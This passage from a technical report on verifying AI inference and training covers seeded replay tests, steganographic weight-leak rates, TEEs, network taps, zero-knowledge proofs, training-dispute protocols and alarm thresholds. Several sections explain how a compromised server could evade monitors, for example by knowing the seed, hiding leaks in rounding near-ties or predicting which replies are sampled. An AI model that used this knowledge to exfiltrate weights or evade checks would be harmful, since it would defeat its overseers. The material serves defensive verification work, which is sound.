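| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.159 | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.120 | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The test caught every attack by a server without the seed and raised no false alarms. Keeping the seed away from the program that chooses tokens, for instance in an isolated sampler, is therefore a valuable protection. A server that knows the seed can make its mismatches look like rounding errors, and on the two mixture-of-experts models it nearly always escaped detection. Even with an honest server, these models produced three to four times as many mismatches as the dense ones, including more where the expected token was well ahead. Expert routing may be the reason, but four models are too few to establish that.

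Lower leak rates were harder to detect on the dense models too. At 0.018 bits per token, the test caught 46% of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B, and at 0.007 it caught none.

The researchers drew all 1,000 series for each setting from the same 250 replies, so the percentages are less certain than they look. They also ran one request at a time. A busy server would probably produce more honest mismatches, which would make an attacker's mismatches harder to detect.

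At 0.03 bits per token, a compromised server can leak a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 replies of the average length in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test. Limiting leaks through replies therefore protects large secrets such as model weights much better than it protects passwords, keys or short customer prompts.

### How traffic volume changes the leak time

After a 200-fold slowdown, leaking a model's weights can take months or only days, depending on how much text leaves the data centre. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic per day. The slowdown raises the time to leak the weights from about one day to more than 200. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, that cluster could leak 40 million bits per second, or a 1 TB model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every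 GPU is fully occupied and the attacker controls every reply.

A cap on total outbound traffic limits the leak directly. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves the data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. A cap also limits attackers who don't mind being discovered. Text compresses much better than weights, so an operator can compress the replies and set a tighter cap without cutting off customers. In the strictest version, the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply.

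Images and audio take far more data than text, so they would require a much looser cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) therefore suggests separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from those that assemble the final output, so that the tight cap applies to the language model's own output.

### Prompts and settings that give the server more freedom

An accomplice can choose prompts that create more near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this could break the assumptions of their stronger theorems, but they tested only ordinary conversations and long documents. With prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, the limit on leaks weakened slightly as the prompts got longer. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that hostile prompts can double the possible leak, which reduces the slowdown from 200-fold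 to about 100-fold.

The number of open positions varies even without an attacker. In *Vega-Fafnir*'s tests at temperature zero, the size of the rounding noise was similar across maths, general knowledge and common-sense questions. The share of tokens that the noise changed was less stable, at 0.7% in one group of maths prompts and 1.7% in another from the same collection. An operator who calibrates on a few hundred typical prompts could therefore underestimate the possible leak for an unusual customer.

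Some versions of **speculative decoding** accept any token from the draft model that is likely enough. This gives a compromised server more freedom to choose its output, because the verifier has to accept several tokens at many positions, even with perfect arithmetic. Other versions accept a draft token only if the large model would have chosen the same one. The draft model then affects only the speed, and the verifier can check the reply as usual.

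Sharing the noise between the two models makes such exact agreement more likely. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves that the output does not depend on the draft model if both models use the same Gumbel noise. The proof is for diffusion language models, which can fill in a text's positions in varying order. It does not cover ordinary language models, although the same principle should apply to them. It also does not cover rounding, so near-ties would still leave some freedom in the output.

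### Removing the remaining freedom

In ordinary decoding, the verifier accepts more than one token only because it has to tolerate rounding differences. If the server and verifier compute bitwise identical logits and use the same noise, exactly one token is acceptable at each position, so the server can leak log₂ 1 = 0 bits through its choice of token. For Llama 3.1 8B on one H200, vLLM's batch-invariant mode makes this possible, but it slows serving.

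Recording batch shapes and replaying them has less overhead than using batch-invariant kernels but probably protects less well against an intruder. If the compromised server writes the record, it can report whichever batch size justifies the token it sent, a problem that batch-invariant kernels avoid. To prevent this with replay, a separate trusted machine would have to form the batches or record their shapes.

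Even if the server and verifier can't produce identical logits, an operator can still reduce the server's freedom to choose between tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that when the server finds several acceptable tokens, it should pick one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The verifier applies the same rule, so a near-tie no longer gives the server a choice. The server still has some freedom because rounding can move a token into or out of the acceptable set.

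Cankaya and colleagues propose having a trusted gateway, rather than the server, pick each token. The server would send the gateway about 50 logits per token, and the gateway would add enough noise to mask rounding differences before picking. The researchers estimate that the exchange would take microseconds, compared with about 30 milliseconds for a decode step. Nobody has yet tested whether noise of that size would affect the quality of the replies.

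## Verification between parties that do not trust each other's hardware

Every check described so far relies on at least one machine that somebody trusts, such as a re-run server or a chip with its maker's signing key. Two rival states that agree to limit their AI work may have no machine that both trust. The operator will not copy its weights onto the verifier's computers, and the verifier will not believe what the operator's computers report. A regulator and a company can face a milder version of this problem.

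In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a verifier must check both that each declared workload ran as declared and that the operator ran nothing else, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Most of the methods below handle declared workloads much better than undeclared ones.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attested hardware has the advantage that companies already sell it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points to private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that run in TEEs so that the provider cannot read customers' chats. (Gloria Z wrote it during a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does not necessarily share its views.) A customer's app checks the attestation report before sending any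 data. An auditor could make the same check without seeing any chats. If the attested code includes a safety filter and a log, the auditor knows that requests to that server pass through both.

The main objection is that chip makers hold the signing keys, so a government might pressure one in its own country to forge reports. An operator also has indefinite physical access to its chips, and Gloria Z considers some physical attacks on them fairly easy for a state.

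Genuine reports leave another gap, because each covers only one virtual machine. The host can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no log. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of this capacity, it can take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

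A guarantee processor could close this second gap. IFP, a US think tank, proposes adding one to AI chips, on the path that data takes in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would erase stored secrets and disable the chip if anyone tried to open the enclosure. The processor could attest how much computation went into a model, or that the model passed a safety test, without revealing the weights. It could also enforce a limit on training. IFP estimates that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could produce a mature prototype for industry to develop further.

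But somebody also has to make the guarantee processor, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that two rival states could ever satisfy themselves that a complex chip has no backdoor. Researchers have built a backdoor by changing only how they doped the silicon, which adds no components and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The two states would also have to agree on who signs the processor's updates, since an update can change the rules the processor enforces.

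These objections matter much less if a regulator and a company both accept the same chip maker. Gloria Z thinks that most of the technical flaws can be fixed and that open chip designs would help, but has no settled answer on who should control the keys.

### Recording the traffic and replaying it in a sealed environment

Cankaya's 2026 design needs no chip that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own devices, and both inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which copies a light signal through fused glass fibres. An operator could add the system to existing data centres. A request to Llama 3.1 8B would go through these steps:

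1. The request enters a group of servers through a monitored fibre, and the reply leaves the same way. A network tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting it.
2. Only the hashes leave the data centre. The operator's equipment converts their light signal to an electrical one and back, to remove anything hidden in its wavelength or timing. Splitters let each side check what the other sent.
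3. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic, along with a manifest of which hashes belong to which request.
4. Later, the verifier selects some hashes at random and sends its selection through a one-way link into a sealed environment inside the data centre.
5. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the conditions needed for replay.
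6. Three small clusters receive this material. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the hashes, reassembles the request and recomputes the reply.
7. Each cluster also checks whether the agreement permits this model and this use. If all three verdicts match, the result goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier selected.

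If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. A reply that the clusters can't reproduce is harder to interpret, because the operator may have declared the wrong conditions or a chip may have miscalculated. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result leaves the environment, and the two sides have to investigate.

The GPUs that recompute the reply don't have to be trustworthy. A small, simple device gives the GPU the inputs but not the output that the operator claimed, and compares the two outputs itself. A compromised GPU cannot fake a match without access to the claimed output. If that output is only text, this seems to rule out the more efficient prefill check, because prefill requires giving the GPU the finished reply. The GPU would have to decode the reply again, or the operator would have to commit to some activations as well.

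The design depends on exact replay. If honest clusters could get different results, they would keep raising false disputes, and tolerating those differences would let the operator hide data in its replies. Cankaya therefore uses the record-and-replay method described earlier. That method's log covers only what affects rounding, so the operator would also have to record the seed and the sampling settings.

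Three clusters built from different hardware would have to reproduce the rounding of the operator's GPUs. They could do this in software with Cankaya's emulator or use the operator's type of GPU as an untrusted helper. The network traffic also has to be repeatable. An operating system may divide the same reply into different packets each time, which changes the hashes. The operator must therefore either store the original traffic or use networking software that always produces the same packets.

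The system's biggest weakness is how much physical security it requires. A tap monitors only the traffic that passes through it, and an operator might send data out by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, the 16 GB of weights in the example model would take four years to leak, but a 512-token reply would take at most nine seconds. The limit is therefore much better at preventing large-scale hidden use than occasional hidden requests.

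The sealed environment creates the opposite risk, that the verifier's programmable devices will leak the operator's weights and customers' data they handle. Even a few leaked bits could matter, and a device can leak one bit through each deliberate fault. Training is harder to monitor than inference because the GPUs exchange far more data. The monitored perimeter must either enclose the whole training cluster or have taps that keep up with the cluster's fastest links. The design is still a working draft that Cankaya published to attract criticism, and several of its parts exist only as proposals.

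### Proving a reply without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a reply without the weights or a sealed environment. The operator publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree. For each reply, it then produces a proof that a stated computation gives exactly that reply when applied to the prompt and the committed weights. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer and learns nothing more about the weights.

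Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose the operator claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The operator adds up only over y and sends the resulting formula, 7x + 2. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 are 2 and 9, which add up to 11 as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives 37. The operator sends g(5, y) = 15y + 11. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 11 and 26, which add up to 37.
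3. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, where the new formula gives 71. It checks that g(5, 4) is also 71.

If the operator had claimed 12, it would have needed to send a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x from a large range would almost certainly give a wrong value and carry the error into the next step. Checking a sum over 30 such variables takes only 30 rounds, even though the sum has about a billion terms. In a real system, the operator derives the random choices by hashing its earlier messages, so it can produce the proof alone. The commitment supplies the final value, and lookup tables handle functions such as the exponential.

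These proofs work with whole numbers, while GPUs normally use floating-point numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines an integer version of each model, which the operator must serve instead of the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely token at only 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, the integer version's accuracy on two standard benchmarks was within 1.7 percentage points of the bf16 version's. The specification would have to name the integer version, because a verifier that re-ran the bf16 model would find many mismatches.

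The table shows how proving times have changed. The figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system, come from Cankaya, and those for Anthropic's FlashProve come from Solberg, whose company is developing a rival system.

| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time on one GPU | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 s | No |
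| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, 16 billion active | 24 windows of 1,024 | About 221 s for all 24 | Yes |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds to produce a proof for the smaller Llama 2 7B. Proving on CPUs is much slower. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens for GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion weights, took 526 seconds on 32 CPU threads.

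Solberg reports 40 to 64 times less proving time per weight and token than zkLLM, though part of this gain probably comes from a newer GPU and from leaving out zero knowledge. Generating a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, compared with the factor of at least 10,000 that researchers commonly cited in early 2025. Proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. Checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, and the proof is 135 MiB.

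Sable's proofs reveal some of the model's internal values, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that sets aside 100 to produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day. If Sable produced proofs at that rate, the weights would leak in less than two days. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public, but rival states worry most about models whose weights are closed.

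FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each reply. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it would accept a reply that the server cut short as complete.

Operators can also save time by proving only part of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the operator commits to a whole run and then proves a sample of its layers. The method was tested on models up to Llama 2 70B, though only in a single run at that size. That model has 80 layers, so a sample of eight would have a 10% chance of including any one altered layer. In *Towards Verifiable AI*, the operator opens only the values along one path through the network. The operator can commit to all the values in 5.8 milliseconds and the client can check a proof in 12.44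 milliseconds, but a change elsewhere in the network could go undetected.

Even a complete proof covers only the run that the operator chose to prove. The same GPUs could have done other work before or after it, so Cankaya keeps the network taps even in the version of the design that replaces the sealed environment with proofs. Proving the exact floating-point computation, including its rounding, would let operators keep their existing models, but nobody has shown how to do this efficiently.

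Proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. Proving took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds of proving for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens, not counting the commitment to the weights. If every 512 tokens of a training run needed such a proof, proving a billion tokens would take about eight years on the same equipment.

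### Settling a dispute over a training run

Verifying training takes far less computation if two parties run the same job and only the point where their results differ is examined. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a referee with little computing power resolves any disagreement by finding out which result is wrong. The referee will accept the right result as long as at least one of the parties is honest.

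Suppose a company and a regulator's contractor each train a model for 1,024 steps. They start from the same weights and end with different ones. The referee can ask both for a hash of their weights halfway through. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The referee then halves the remaining range again. Here the two runs first diverge at step 700:

| Round | Compare the weights after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
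|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Match | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Differ | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Match | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | Differ | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Match | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Match | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Match | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | Differ | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Match | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Match | 700 |

Repeated halving takes ten rounds to search 1,024 (2^10) steps. Arun and colleagues use fewer rounds by having each party send many hashes at once. With 32 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first round narrows the dispute to 32 steps. Both parties repeat those steps, about 3% of the training, and send a hash for each one, so the second round finds step 700. For a model with eight billion weights in FP32, 32 checkpoints take up about 1 TB, excluding the optimizer's data.

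The referee next compares the individual operations in the disputed step, such as matrix multiplications. For each operation, both parties send the hash of a record listing the operation and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. Each party's hashes must combine to give the checkpoint hash it sent earlier, so neither can change its account at this stage. The referee finds the first operation where the records differ and recomputes only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

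The procedure works only if honest parties get bitwise identical results, since a rounding difference would look like cheating. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that adds numbers in the same order on every GPU. Unlike the batch-invariant kernels described earlier, it is meant to give matching results on different types of NVIDIA GPU. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but it slowed training and inference with a one-billion-weight Llama model by about 60%. According to Cankaya, RepOps uses FP32, so the slowdown could be greater for an operator who normally trains in bf16.

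The strongest objection is that both parties need the training data and starting weights, and both end up with the finished model. A company might accept this if the contractor is bound to secrecy. A state would be very unlikely to send the same material to a rival, though both could run the disputed part in a sealed environment like Cankaya's. The second run also at least doubles the total computation. If the two parties collude, the referee will accept a wrong result.

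### What a regulator could require now

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI inference. The ratings draw on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, mostly as it stood in May 2026. Ansari rates 15 as "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. The table gives the ratings that matter most for checking a computation.

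| Mechanism | Rating | What the four providers offer |
|---|---|---|
| Token counts for each request | Deployable | All four report them |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | Deployable | Anthropic and Google sign them, but outsiders cannot verify their origin |
| Attested inference in a TEE | Two to three years | Google and Amazon sell protected machines, but none of the four offers attested inference through its model API |
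| Logs of which experts processed a request | Two to three years | None shares them with customers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Five to ten years | None |
| A signed certificate linking each reply to its prompt, weights and hardware | Five to ten years | None |
| Energy use for each request | Speculative | None |

Attested inference is probably the most realistic new requirement a regulator could impose. The hardware exists, and the services Gloria Z describes show that companies can build products on it. Ansari attributes the absence of attested inference from the main model APIs to product decisions rather than missing technology.

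The rating for zero-knowledge proofs already looks somewhat pessimistic. Ansari wrote in September 2026 that the proofs had been demonstrated only for small models, but zkLLM had handled a model with 13 billion weights two years earlier, and Solberg published results for one with 32 billion in November. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

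Existing rules give regulators little help with inference. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ansari finds that this threshold and comparable ones in the US and UK impose no duties related to a model's later use.

The prospects for verification are much worse between rival states. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Baker and colleagues expect that such a state could get around chip-based checks and network taps until researchers solve several open problems. They also suggest using whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology and could uncover a hidden data centre, which no tap or proof would reveal. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation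 and how loyal those people are.

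## Setting sampling rates, alarm thresholds and responses

An operator who serves Llama 3.1 8B has to decide how many replies to re-run, which scores trigger an alarm, and how staff should respond. The examples below assume a million replies a day, 512 tokens per reply, and ten GPUs that share the traffic equally.

### How many replies to check

Checking 1% of replies means replaying 10,000 a day, or about five million tokens. Because prefill is much faster than decoding, the replays add only 0.2% to 0.3% to the decoding work.

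Suppose an intruder alters 500 replies in one day. The chance that the verifier selects at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. But the test may not recognise an altered reply when it sees one. If it catches only one in ten, the chance of an alarm from these replies falls to about 39%. In general, the chance is

P = 1 − (1 − s × d)^m

where s is the share of replies checked, d is the share of altered replies that the test catches, and m is the number of altered replies. If the intruder does the same every day for a week, the chance rises to 97%. To reach 99% within a single day, the operator would have to check about 9% of all replies.

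Larger services can check a smaller share of their traffic and still sample the same number of malicious messages. Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much traffic a verifier must sample to include 1,000 malicious messages. They assume 1 TB of text a day, or 500 million messages of 2 KB each. If 1% are malicious, a sample of about 0.02% is enough on average. At the same 1% rate, a service with a million messages a day would need to sample 10%. They say the required percentage depends mainly on the proportion of malicious messages, but it depends just as much on the total volume.

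Honest replies cause most of the alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, the 10,000 daily replays produce about 100 false alarms, while the 500 altered replies produce an average of 0.5 real alarms. Only about one alarm in 200 is real, and at 15 minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 25 hours a day reviewing them. Checking more replies increases false and real alarms in proportion. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more altered replies.

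### Pooling scores by user, machine or time

An operator can reduce false alarms by averaging the scores of several replies and testing the average. This works best when the altered replies are grouped together. If all 500 altered replies go to one customer who receives only those replies, the day's sample will contain about five of them, or some 2,600 tokens. The seeded test needs only about 300 tokens to recognise 4-bit weights, so it would almost certainly detect that change. If the intruder scatters the 500 replies among all customers, averaging by customer won't help, and the operator has to look for extreme scores on individual replies.

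Averaging results separately for each machine makes a faulty one easier to find. The sample includes about 42 replies an hour from each of the ten GPUs. If one GPU used an 8-bit KV cache by mistake, the test would need at most 5,000 of its tokens, so it would find the fault in about 15 minutes. Averaging over all ten machines would make the effect a tenth as large. The test would then need about 100 times as many tokens, because random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Tokens from all ten machines arrive ten times as fast, so detection would take about ten times as long.

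Short time windows reveal sudden faults quickly, while long ones collect enough evidence to detect mild faults or faults affecting small customers. A customer with 200 replies a day contributes only two to the sample, so detecting the 8-bit cache from that customer's replies alone could take five days. The operator can shorten this delay by checking a larger share of small customers' replies.

Testing ten machines every hour takes 240 tests a day, which would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a day at a false positive rate of 1%. Testing 1,000 customers daily would add ten more. It's therefore best to decide how many false alarms staff can handle in total before setting the threshold for each test. To limit false alarms to an average of one a week across all these tests, each test needs a false positive rate of about 0.012%.

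No single way of grouping outputs suits every attack. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker could use all the replies to one user, the first token of many users' replies, or everything from one GPU. They deliberately leave the choice of grouping to the operator.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

The calculations above hold only if the server can't predict which replies the verifier will check. If the verifier checks every hundredth reply, a compromised server can count replies and alter any of the other 990,000 without risk of detection.

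To prevent this, the gateway can log each reply before it can be selected for checking. A separate machine then hashes the log entry with a secret key and selects the reply if the result falls in the lowest 1% of possible values. The server doesn't have the key, so it cannot search for a reply that will escape the check. If the operator later gives a retired key to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that the operator checked every reply it should have. The verifier should take everything it needs from the log, because a request to the server for more data would reveal the selection and give the server a chance to change its records.

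### Calibration and planted faults

The operator sets each threshold from honest runs, using whole replies grouped as they are in production. Very low false positive rates are hard to measure directly. Even if 25,000 honest groups cause no alarm, the true rate could still be 0.012%, and at 42 replies per group this test would take over a million replies. For rates this low, Karvonen and colleagues suggest fitting a statistical model to the scores. A fitted threshold is less certain, so the operator should compare the expected and actual numbers of alarms during the first weeks.

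Any change of GPU type, number of GPUs, driver, vLLM version or attention kernel requires recalibration. The effect of a change depends on the model. In Karvonen and colleagues' honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the score that one token in 1,000 exceeded was the same on the H200 and the A100. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 0.01 on the H200 and 4.02 on the A100, so a threshold set on one GPU would be useless on the other.

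Recalibration can also hide a fault, because scores from a faulty new version would become the baseline. Before accepting the new scores, the operator should run the old and new versions on the same prompts and find out why the scores differ.

To check whether the alarms work, the operator plants a fault in a test machine and runs the machine on stored prompts. Its replies go into the log but never reach customers. The table shows what Karvonen and colleagues measured when they did this with Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. The last column omits tokens that the verifier's filters excluded.

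| Configuration | Tokens that match the re-run | Tokens that the verifier's filters exclude | Score that 1% of tokens exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 99% | 0.04% | 0.00 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.92% | 1.04 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 97% | 0.29% | 0.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.85% | 0.09 |
| Top-p 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 97% | 0.00% | 1.12 |
| Random choice among the top 32 for 1% of tokens | 98% | 0.91% | 0.00 |
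| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.04% | 5.58 |

These patterns also help staff identify the cause of a real alarm. An 8-bit cache, a higher temperature and a lower top-p all leave 97% of tokens matching. However, the higher temperature produces many tokens that the filters exclude, while the lower top-p produces almost none.

Planted replies should go through the same selection process as other replies. The verifier should pick about ten out of 1,000, and if it picks none, the selection is almost certainly broken. Staff on duty should not know which alarms are planted, because the exercise also tests whether they act. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after a genuine alarm. Even if staff and software catch all of 20 planted faults, they could still be missing up to 14% of such faults.

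### What to do when an alarm goes off

Rinberg and colleagues propose a deeper audit when discrepancies exceed a set threshold. They do not give a fixed order of steps, but the following one is reasonable for a suspected fault:

1. Repeat the request on the same machine, with the logged seed and batch shape.
2. Repeat it on another machine of the same type.
3. Remove the first machine from service if the mismatch recurs only there.
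4. Copy the logs, software versions and hardware records to storage that the machine cannot change, before anyone restarts or repairs it.
5. Investigate the cause, and return the machine to service only after it passes the same test.

If both machines produce the mismatch, the cause is probably something they share, such as a new release, or a fault in the verifier. Rolling back the release is then more useful than removing machines. If neither machine produces the mismatch, the alarm may have come from rounding or an intermittent fault. One of the defective GPUs at ByteDance went wrong in only one of 50 identical runs. At that rate, the operator would need about 150 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the error again. The operator should therefore count alarms per machine even when the repeats show no mismatch.

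If the mismatch looks deliberate, the operator should disconnect the machine before repeating anything, because a repeat could warn the intruder. Staff should also copy the machine's memory before switching it off, since the intruder's code may exist nowhere else.

Automatic removal needs a limit because a bad threshold could flag all ten machines at once and shut down the service. If more than two fail within an hour, a person should check the latest release and the verifier before the system removes any more.

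### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how three bugs degraded some of Claude's replies in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. After one message went to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too, so some users had far more bad replies than others. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message.

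The second bug was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug went back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Parts of the calculation used different precisions and so ranked different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they deployed what they believed was a proper fix. The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. Without it, the step that finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. Switching on debugging tools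 could also change the results. Karvonen and colleagues describe the second and third bugs as one, but Anthropic traces the foreign characters to the separate misconfiguration.

Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. The last entry in Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September.

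A seeded replay would probably have caught the second and third bugs within hours. Anthropic reports no such test, so this is an inference from how the bugs worked. The error would have been detectable even if the reply later recovered, and nobody would have had to read the conversation. However, the verifier would have needed different compiled code, because one with the same TPU software might have repeated the error. The faulty step gave correct results on CPUs.

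A simpler test, comparing the length of each request with the type of server that handled it, would probably have caught the first bug. A replay might also have caught it if the operator averaged scores by server type. Averaging across all traffic would have diluted the effect 125-fold, because the bug initially affected only 0.8% of requests. Anthropic doesn't explain why the wrong servers gave worse replies, so it is unclear how much their tokens would have differed.

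Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems. It also replaced the approximate search for the most probable tokens with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Kimi K2 and its vendors

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies serve them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) describes K2's performance as inconsistent across vendors. Its test focuses on tool calling, in which the model calls outside software, for example to run a search. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a vendor the official prompts and compares how each reply ends and any tool calls it contains with the results from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity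 on these rather coarse statistics.

A low score doesn't reveal the cause, but one engineer traced a similar failure in detail. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running 4,000 test requests on K2 with vLLM. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on the same test, and the vLLM server made 218. The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out a setting that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text.
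- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the chat template printed the list's code into the prompt.
- vLLM's parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers had a slightly different format. Moonshot's service avoids this by correcting the identifiers in earlier messages first.

After fixes to the first two, valid calls rose to 971 according to the text, or 1,007 according to the results table, which may come from a different run. The table still lists 318 invalid calls, some of which requested tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents such requests by restricting the tokens the model can choose, so part of the gap between a vendor and the official service can come from software that Moonshot did not publish with the weights.

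The best test for the first two faults would probably have been to build the tokenized prompt independently and compare it with the one the server used. This too is an inference, although the vLLM article calls token numbers the "ultimate ground truth" for subtle problems. The comparison would have failed on the first affected request, before the model produced anything. A seeded replay would have missed both faults if the verifier started from the server's logged tokens, because it would have repeated the malformed prompt and found a match. The replay would also have missed the parser fault, which occurred after the model had chosen its tokens. The verifier has to compare the final response that the customer receives to catch that fault.

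Wrong sampling settings were another common cause, and a seeded replay should detect them. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark scores for the later K2 Thinking model to such settings. Moonshot now enforces temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95 for thinking mode in its own service. It also published a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6, including long maths problems that expose KV cache bugs and damage from quantization. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours, so it suits checks before a release better than hourly monitoring.

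### A low-cost and a high-assurance set-up

Both set-ups in the table are for Llama 3.1 8B on H200 GPUs. In both, the verifier builds the prompt from the customer's original message and compares the final response as well as the tokens.

| | Low-cost | High-assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Virtual machine with its own GPU, outbound traffic blocked by default | Attested confidential virtual machine on a dedicated server, two independent network barriers |
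| Computation | Ordinary kernels, logged seeds | Batch-invariant kernels, seeds from a separate trusted generator |
| Output checks | 1% of replies, scores averaged by machine and customer | 10% of replies, exact matching |
| Verifier | One server run by the same team | Isolated server run by another team, with independently built software |
| Hardware checks | Error-correcting memory, repeats after an alarm | Also checksums and hashing of the weights at random times |
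| Response | Staff follow up alarms and remove machines | Automatic disconnection, with regular planted faults |
| Deviations left uncovered | Rare altered replies, slow leaks through near-ties, an administrator who reads memory | Faults shared by server and verifier, flaws in the weights or specification, timing and power channels, forged attestation |

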